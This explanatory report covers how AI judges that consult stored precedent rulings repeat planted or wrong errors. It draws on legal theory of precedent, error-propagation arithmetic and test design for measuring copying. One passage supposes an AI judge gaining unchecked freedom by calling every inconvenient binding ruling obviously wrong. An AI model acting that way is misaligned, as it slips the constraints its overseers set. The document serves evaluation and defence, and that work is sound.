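Copies that have already reached the store are harder to remove. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that save general rules drawn from their past tasks. A faulty rule leads to a bad action, which the agent records. Later, the agent may derive the same faulty rule from that record. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. Deleting the first rule leaves the record and the new rule in place.

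They describe the process with three probabilities: that a new rule draws on records made under a faulty rule, that the new rule is itself faulty, and that the agent saves it. Their product is the chance that one attempt at writing a rule produces a stored faulty rule that drew on such records. This differs from the reproduction number, which is the total number of stored errors that one error causes.

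The evidence for this process is suggestive. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as faulty if agents succeeded noticeably less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. However, the analysis can't rule out that a rule and its ancestor were both flagged because they come up on hard tasks.

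In a separate test of the effect of saving rules, agents wrote guidance for the task at hand, then either discarded it or stored it for later. Discarding it improved success in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. This is good evidence that saved guidance can do harm, but the harm could come from reusing the original faulty rules as well as from writing new ones.

The written principles in a refund system come from outside and don't change when a judge misreads them. The nearest equivalent to the agents' rules is a reason saved with a ruling, such as "the return period starts on delivery". A wrong approval saved without a reason mostly affects similar cases, but a judge can apply a wrong reason to cases that look quite different. If each new ruling lists the precedents the judge saw, an auditor who finds an error can trace the later rulings it may have influenced. Some of those rulings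 will still be right, so the auditor has to decide each case again rather than delete them all.

### Choosing which rulings to save

Saving only a random share of new rulings gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose a shop has 1,000 stored rulings and decides another 10,000 cases, retrieving three precedents for each, with every stored ruling equally likely to be retrieved. If the shop saves all its new rulings, it retrieves each original ruling an average of 3 × ln(11), or about 7.2, times. If it saves half, the average rises to 6 × ln(6), or about 10.8, because there are fewer rulings to choose from. With a copying probability of 0.3, R falls only from 2.2 to 1.6.

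A check that rejects wrong rulings works better. In the first example, a checker who catches 80% of copied errors lowers s from 0.5 to 0.1 and R from 0.75 to 0.15. The checker should see the case and the rules but not the precedents, because a checker who sees a wrong precedent may copy it too. If that happens 30% of the time, and the checker catches 80% of errors the rest of the time, 44% of copied errors pass the check and R is 0.33.

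Checking a ruling against the store itself is particularly unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues' system had no feedback on whether its answers were right, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with distorted records, because its answers agreed with the records. When a smaller version of the system checked and repaired all its answers on a standard test, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong.

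Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check new rules before an agent saved them. In an online shopping task, this raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved rules to the agent that normally discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for these figures, but the drop is a reason to test a filter by how well judges perform with the filtered store, since a rule can pass the check and still be unhelpful.

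A shop could also remove precedents that have led to bad results. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that an agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. When they checked results against known answers, the deletions improved all three agents, and the health-records agent's accuracy rose from 38.89% to 42.65%. When a language model judged the results instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. The rule also acts late, because an error in the first example has already caused an average of 0.75 new wrong rulings by its fifth retrieval.

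The most cautious rule is to save only rulings that judges made without seeing precedents. Judges can still use the store for everyday decisions, but the shop doesn't save those decisions. A separate group decides a sample of cases from the written principles alone, and the shop saves their rulings. This group will make mistakes too, but it can't copy them from the store, so R is zero. The shop must pay to have some cases decided twice, and the store will grow more slowly.

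## How much error propagation is acceptable

In many courts, judges have a duty to follow precedent even when it is wrong, so a limit on copied errors can't simply assume that copying a wrong ruling is a fault. Legal scholars have long argued about when judges should follow precedents they believe to be wrong. An evaluator needs a position on that question before deciding what counts as failing a planted-error test.

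### The case for following wrong rulings

In *Precedent* (1987), quoted in Fallon (2001), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a true argument from precedent gives weight to a past decision even if we now believe it was a mistake. Past rulings don't constrain a judge who follows them only after agreeing with them, because that judge would have ruled the same way without them. This is the most serious objection to planted-error tests, because a judge who never repeats a planted error may be giving precedents no weight.

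Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, separates precedent from analogy on the same ground. A clerk who looks up an old case for guidance may set it aside as unhelpful, but must follow a binding precedent that plainly raises the same question, even if the clerk disagrees with it.

Schauer also proposed a test of whether a court really follows precedent, which *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Edmundson, 2007) examines. The test counts how often judges rule differently than they otherwise would have, solely because of the obligation to follow precedent. This rate is very close to the copying probability. Schauer would conclude from a high rate that precedent matters to the court, while an evaluator of AI judges would conclude that the judge repeats mistakes. The motive may differ, since Edmundson insists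 that a judge follows precedent only by treating the past decision as a reason. A judge who copies without reading the rules isn't honouring an obligation, but the rulings look the same.

In his dissent in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932), US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave a practical argument for following wrong rulings. The majority ruled that the federal government couldn't tax an oil company's income from land it leased from the state of Oklahoma, because they saw no difference in principle from *Gillespie v. Oklahoma*, a ruling from ten years earlier. Brandeis thought *Gillespie* was wrong and wanted to overrule it. But he also wrote that following precedent is usually wise, because in most matters it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right".

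He added that this commonly holds even for serious errors, provided the legislature can correct them. Congress can't easily correct the Court's reading of the Constitution. By Brandeis's count, only two constitutional amendments had reversed decisions of the Court, and one of those took eighteen years of agitation. He therefore thought the Court should be more willing to overrule constitutional decisions than others.

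By this reasoning, a shop can tolerate a settled misreading of its return policy for a while. If its clerks have always counted the return period from delivery instead of purchase, the manager can rewrite the policy in an afternoon or tell the clerks to stop. Until then, customers at least get the same answer from every clerk.

Brandeis gave less weight to constitutional rulings that only apply an accepted rule to particular facts, because the earlier court may have had poor evidence or conditions may have changed since. Most rulings in a store of past refund decisions resemble these. A decision that one customer's lamp was damaged settles very little about the next customer's lamp, so the value of keeping rules settled gives a judge hardly any reason to repeat a mistake made in the first case.

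### Demonstrable errors

Caleb Nelson's *Stare Decisis and Demonstrably Erroneous Precedents* (2001), quoted in the online article *Judge made law*, offers a reply to Schauer's objection. Nelson accepts that precedent would mean nothing if courts could overrule a decision just because they would have decided differently. But a demonstrably erroneous decision is worse than one the court merely disagrees with, because it falls outside the range of readings the law allows. A court can refuse to follow such decisions and still be bound by every decision within that range.

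The shop's rules don't define damage, so a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether a small scratch counts. Approving the return of an undamaged lamp after three years is indefensible. On Nelson's view, a later judge may owe deference to the ruling on the scratch but owes none to the ruling on the undamaged lamp. Planted errors that independent experts have unanimously rejected are like the ruling on the undamaged lamp. Many of the borderline requests in Yao and colleagues' experiments are closer to the scratched lamp, and following the recorded decision in those cases may not be a fault.

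The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* similarly points out that precedent can matter even if it binds courts only to correct decisions. When the law permits more than one outcome, a past decision can bind later courts without having been a mistake. Lawyers often overlook such disputes and assume that precedent must bind courts to wrong decisions, since an instruction to follow only correct ones would add nothing to the law. Common law courts do treat wrong decisions as binding too, though some courts have a limited power to overrule them.

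A weakness of Nelson's reply is that somebody has to decide which errors are demonstrable. In *Precedent and Discretion*, Baude (2019) criticises Justice Clarence Thomas's version of the theory, arguing that such approaches leave individual justices substantial freedom to keep or reject precedents, which turns precedent "from a tool to constrain discretion into a tool to expand discretion". An AI judge could gain the same freedom by declaring every inconvenient ruling obviously wrong. In a test, the judge's opinion of the errors doesn't matter because experts have established them beforehand, but once the judge is deciding real cases, nobody has checked the precedents it rejects.

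The arguments for following wrong rulings also differ in strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equality doesn't require anyone to repeat a mistake. A customer who wrongly received a refund was lucky, and the next customer has no claim to the same luck. This weakens the argument that a refund desk that wrongly paid one customer must pay everyone with a stronger claim. Equality has more force when the rules leave the answer open, because the earlier customer then got a permissible outcome and the later one can fairly ask for the same.

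People's expectations are a poor argument by themselves for following past rulings, because customers can only rely on those rulings if the shop already has a practice of following them. Predictability is a better argument because it lets people plan. This can sometimes justify following a wrong ruling, but only if the benefit outweighs the harm the ruling does.

### Binding, persuasive or illustrative

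Whether a judge should repeat a planted error depends on whether the precedents are binding, persuasive (evidence of how the rules apply) or merely illustrative. The organisation running the system has to declare which they are.

| Declared status | What the judge should do with a wrong ruling on the same facts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Follow it, unless the judge has the power to overrule it | Departing from it without that power |
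| Persuasive | Give it the weight that the store's accuracy justifies | Following it more often than that |
| Illustrative | Apply the written principles | Any increase in wrong rulings |

The binding version of Chen and Zhang's case law grounding belongs in the top row. Yao and colleagues told their judges to apply the written criteria and did not make the precedents binding, so their setup could belong in either the persuasive or the illustrative row. A match rate of 17% on cases where the judge is 95% sure could be reasonable for persuasive precedents that are right 80% of the time, but would be too high for illustrative ones.

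*Precedent as Permission* (Re, 2021) describes a status between binding and illustrative, in which a court may rely on a precedent but doesn't have to. An evaluator can't score individual rulings under this status, because neither following a wrong precedent nor rejecting it breaks a rule. The organisation could still object to the overall result.

A system of binding precedent needs a way to handle wrong rulings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explain that later common-law courts may disregard a decision made *per incuriam*, which means the earlier court failed to consider a precedent that bound it. A shop could make a similar exception for rulings by clerks who overlooked a written rule. A judge with no power to overrule could follow the ruling and report the conflict to a manager. The evaluator would then measure the share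 of planted errors the judge reports, since the judge should follow nearly all of them.

Judges can also *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that justifies a different result without implying that the old ruling was wrong. Evaluators who test a system of binding precedent should therefore choose target cases with no such difference, or they will count sound distinctions as disobedience.

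A wrong ruling that binds later judges can affect cases that don't resemble it. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that respecting a precedent means adjusting one's other beliefs as if its holding were true. If a shop's judge must accept that the return period starts on delivery, it may also have to reconsider when the warranty starts. A test that only uses near-copies of the planted case would miss such effects.

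Declaring precedents binding doesn't guarantee that judges will treat them that way. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a review of a book by Randy Kozel, Schauer reports that most empirical studies found precedent rarely determined outcomes in the US Supreme Court, although its opinions constantly cite earlier decisions. Edmundson thinks Schauer exaggerates. Precedent may still influence a judge who already agrees with it, and it can spare a judge without strong views from having to form them. A count of reversed decisions would miss both effects.

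### Putting a number on the limit

Courts usually express their limits on error in words rather than numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that can overrule its own decisions generally needs more reason to do so than the belief that a decision was wrong. The decision may have to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong, for example. A judge can apply such a standard to a single case, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

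Yao and colleagues set a target for verification of cutting the influence of wrong labels by at least 70%, but a relative target doesn't limit how much influence remains. A 70% cut would reduce DeepSeek's label effect from 41.7 points to 12.5, which may be too much for one organisation and harmless for another. An absolute limit needs some other basis, such as the four standards below.

### Breaking even

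The most modest requirement is that the judge should be more accurate with precedents than without them. Suppose correct precedents add g percentage points of accuracy and wrong ones cost h points. If a share q of the precedents is wrong, the average change is:

(1 − q)g − qh

This is positive as long as

q < g / (g + h)

When a correct precedent adds 8 points and a wrong one subtracts 12, precedents help on average until 40% of them are wrong. They still add an average of 6 points when 10% are wrong, and 3 points when 25% are wrong.

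In the copying model, a correct precedent removes a share c of the judge's errors, so g = ce. A wrong one turns a share c of correct rulings into errors, so h = c(1 − e). The break-even point is ce / c, or e. A judge who copies correct and wrong decisions equally often therefore benefits from a store only if it is wrong less often than the judge. In the example, the judge must be wrong 40% of the time when deciding alone. A judge who is wrong in 5% of cases needs a store with fewer than 5% errors, however rarely that judge copies.

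Judges who learn something from precedents other than which ruling to copy can tolerate more errors. On Yao and colleagues' arithmetic cases, correct precedents raised DeepSeek's accuracy by about 14 points, and precedents with reversed rulings hardly changed it. If these estimates are right, h, the accuracy lost to wrong precedents, is about zero, and precedents help at any error share. But the data are also compatible with a loss of about 14 points, which would put the break-even point near 50%.

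Breaking even is a weak standard, because a shop with 39% of its precedents wrong would meet it in the first example, even though correcting them would add almost 8 points of accuracy. The average can also hide losses on particular types of case. Suppose 10% of precedents are wrong overall, but 60% are wrong for returns of damaged goods. Precedents would still add 6 points of accuracy across the shop, but rulings on damaged goods would be 4 points less accurate than without precedents.

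The formula also assumes that the precedents for each target are either all right or all wrong. If judges see a mixture, an evaluator needs the dose-response curve to calculate the average change. And q has to describe the precedents that judges see, not every precedent in the store.

### No worse than trained people

An organisation that replaces annotators with an AI judge might accept whatever rate of copying it accepted from the annotators. Without published figures for annotators, it would have to test both on the same cases, rules and planted errors.

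Whether the human or AI judges look better can depend on the measure used to compare them. Suppose the annotators err in 20% of cases on their own and copy 10% of the time, while the AI judge errs in 3% of cases on its own and copies 20% of the time. When shown a planted error, the annotators are wrong 28% of the time and the AI judge 22% (the match rate). The AI judge gives customers better rulings but is twice as likely to copy a stored error. The match rate is the better measure for customers with current cases, and the copying probability is better for a store that saves new rulings.

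An AI judge that copies errors at the same rate as human judges can still do more damage. If each of a hundred annotators copies one error in ten, their mistakes are likely to fall on different cases, and a colleague may notice that two similar customers got different answers. A single AI judge may copy the same error every time it comes up, so its rulings look consistent and nobody has a reason to check them. It may also decide many more cases than the people it replaces.

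Finding no significant difference between the groups doesn't establish that the AI judge is as good, because a small test will rarely find a difference even if there is one. The evaluator has to state beforehand how much worse would still be acceptable, then show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is below that margin. If both groups have a true error rate of 20% when shown a planted error, the sample-size formula used for annotators gives about 1,000 rulings per group for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 250 for a margin of 10.

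Human performance may not be a good standard for AI judges. If annotators copy half of the errors they see, an AI judge that matches them would still have a serious problem.

### A reproduction number below 1

When judges' rulings go back into the store, a natural limit is a reproduction number (R) below 1, so that chains of copied errors tend to die out. They can still grow long. At R = 0.9, a chain averages 1 / (1 − R) = 10 wrong rulings, including the original error.

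An organisation could limit that total instead. To keep it to at most T wrong rulings per original error, R can be at most 1 − 1/T. If the shop accepts one copy for every four original errors, T is 1.25 and R can be at most 0.2.

The reproduction number, R, depends on the judge and on other factors, such as how quickly the shop corrects its records. If the search retrieves a wrong ruling ten times a year, the judge copies it 30% of the time, and the shop saves every ruling, R is 3 over a year. If the shop finds and removes each wrong ruling after three months, R falls to 0.75.

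Courts can be slow to make such corrections. In a footnote, Brandeis recorded that the Supreme Court had approvingly cited *Blackstone v. Miller*, a decision about state taxes, fifteen times in the 27 years before overruling it. This shows how often a court can rely on a decision it later rejects, although the outcomes of those fifteen cases weren't necessarily wrong.

R doesn't count wrong rulings that are never saved as precedents. If the shop saves no new rulings, R is zero even for a judge who copies every error. Suppose each wrong precedent in that shop reaches five later customers, and the judge copies it 30% of the time. On average, 1.5 of those customers get a wrong ruling because of it, but R is still zero. An organisation that adopts this standard needs a separate limit on the copying probability.

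### Stricter limits for more harmful errors

The break-even formula treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true. On a forum, wrongly keeping an advert is an annoyance, but keeping a threat can put somebody in danger. If correct precedents mostly prevent minor mistakes and wrong ones mostly cause serious mistakes, the organisation can give the serious mistakes a higher weight, w:

q < g / (g + wh)

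With g = 8 and h = 12, the limit is 40% if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. It falls to about 12% if the mistakes that wrong precedents cause are five times as harmful, and to about 6% if they are ten times as harmful.

The formula doesn't determine the weights. People may disagree about whether a wrongful removal is twice or twenty times as bad as a missed advert, and the limit depends heavily on the answer. The organisation should set the weights before anyone sees the results, because an evaluator who chose them afterwards could make almost any result acceptable.

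Brandeis's argument is a reason to consider how easily an error can be corrected as well as how much harm it does. A shop can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late with an apology. Restoring a wrongly removed comment a week later may be useless if the discussion has ended. A wrong label is even harder to undo once a developer has used it to train a model, because deleting the label doesn't remove what the model learned. Error limits should be tighter for such labels than for identical rulings that each affect only one customer.

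Separate limits for serious errors also require separate tests. A judge might copy 2% of planted errors overall but 20% of those involving threats. If only ten of 300 test cases involve threats, the judge would copy two of those ten errors on average, with about an 11% chance of copying none.

### How much data a claimed rate needs

A judge who copies none of the planted errors in a test can still have a copying rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no copies in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 60 trials and a rate of 5%, this is 4.6%, so 60 trials without a copy show only that the rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The upper limit at that confidence level is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a copy, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

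Requiring a perfect score would fail many good judges. A judge who copies 2% of errors is well within a 5% limit, but has only a 30% chance of completing 60 trials without copying any. A longer test can allow a few copies and give the same assurance. If the test has 181 trials and allows up to four copies, a judge whose true rate is 5% passes less than 5% of the time, while a judge whose rate is 2% passes about 70% of the time.

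These calculations count every ruling that matches a planted error as a copy, but a judge may make the same error on its own. Subtracting the judge's own errors adds uncertainty. Suppose a judge rules wrongly in 10% of 300 trials without precedents and in 12% of 300 trials with planted errors. The estimated copying probability is about 2%, but the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true figure could be as high as 8%. Testing whether copying stays below a low limit therefore works best on cases that the judge almost always gets right without precedents.

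Trials that use the same planted ruling also aren't independent. If one wrong approval is particularly tempting, judges will copy it in many of its trials. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if trials with the same ruling are no more alike than others and 1 if they always have the same result. With m trials per ruling and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is:

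total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An evaluator who runs 300 trials with 30 planted rulings has ten trials per ruling. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the 300 trials count as about 158 independent trials. If the judge never copies a planted ruling, the upper limit for the copying rate is about 1.9% instead of 1%.

Running more trials with the same 30 rulings soon stops helping, so it is better to write more planted rulings. Even 3,000 trials, 100 per ruling, count as only about 275 independent trials, and no number of trials would count as more than 300. The same correction applies when one annotator decides many cases, or when an AI judge decides the same case repeatedly. If an AI judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the correlation is 1, and a hundred repetitions count as one trial.

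If judges copy none of the planted errors, all the results are identical, so the evaluator can't use them to estimate the correlation. The evaluator has to estimate it from a pilot with errors that are more tempting to copy, or assume a cautious value before the test.

### Judges who ignore every precedent

A judge who never looks at past rulings has a copying probability and a reproduction number of zero. Such a judge would pass any test that only limits copying, but would lose the benefit of correct precedents. In the break-even example, a correct precedent raises accuracy by 8 points and a wrong one lowers it by 12. If 95% of a store's precedents are correct, ignoring them lowers accuracy by 7 points, which adds 700 wrong rulings over 10,000 cases.

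The table compares three hypothetical judges who would each err in 20% of cases without precedents. Each sees one precedent per case. The first ignores it. The second copies it 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The third checks it against the rules, and copies 60% of correct precedents but only 10% of wrong ones.

| Share of wrong rulings | Beside a planted error | Beside a correct precedent | Store 10% wrong | Store 25% wrong |
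|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores precedents | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Copies precedents | 68% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Checks precedents | 28% | 8% | 10% | 13% |

The judge who ignores precedents would rank first in a test with only planted errors. But when 10% of the stored rulings are wrong, this judge makes twice as many mistakes as the one who checks precedents, and more than the one who copies every one. Copying becomes worse than ignoring precedents once more than 20% of the stored rulings are wrong, because the judges' own error rate is 20%.

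Ignoring past rulings can be unfair even when every ruling is defensible, and a test that marks rulings only as right or wrong would miss this unfairness. Suppose two customers return lamps with similar scratches after 20 days, and the rules allow the shop to decide either way. If the judge ignores the first ruling, one customer may get a refund and the other may not. The argument from equality is strongest in cases like this.

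To detect this failure, an evaluator should include as many correct precedents as planted errors and require the correct ones to raise accuracy by a minimum amount. If they raise it from 80% to 88%, the evaluator needs about 330 independent rulings with them and 330 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cases also have to be difficult enough to leave room for improvement. A judge who is right 99% of the time without precedents can't gain more than one percentage point, so the clear cases that are ideal for detecting copying won't work for measuring this gain.

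The evaluator can add some cases that the written rules leave open but past rulings have settled, such as whether a scratch counts as damage. Half of the judges would see precedents that treat scratches as damage, and the other half would see precedents that don't. If precedents are binding, the two groups should reach opposite rulings. If precedents are only persuasive, the groups' rulings should still differ clearly. If both groups rule the same way, the judges have not used the precedents, however well they resisted the planted errors.
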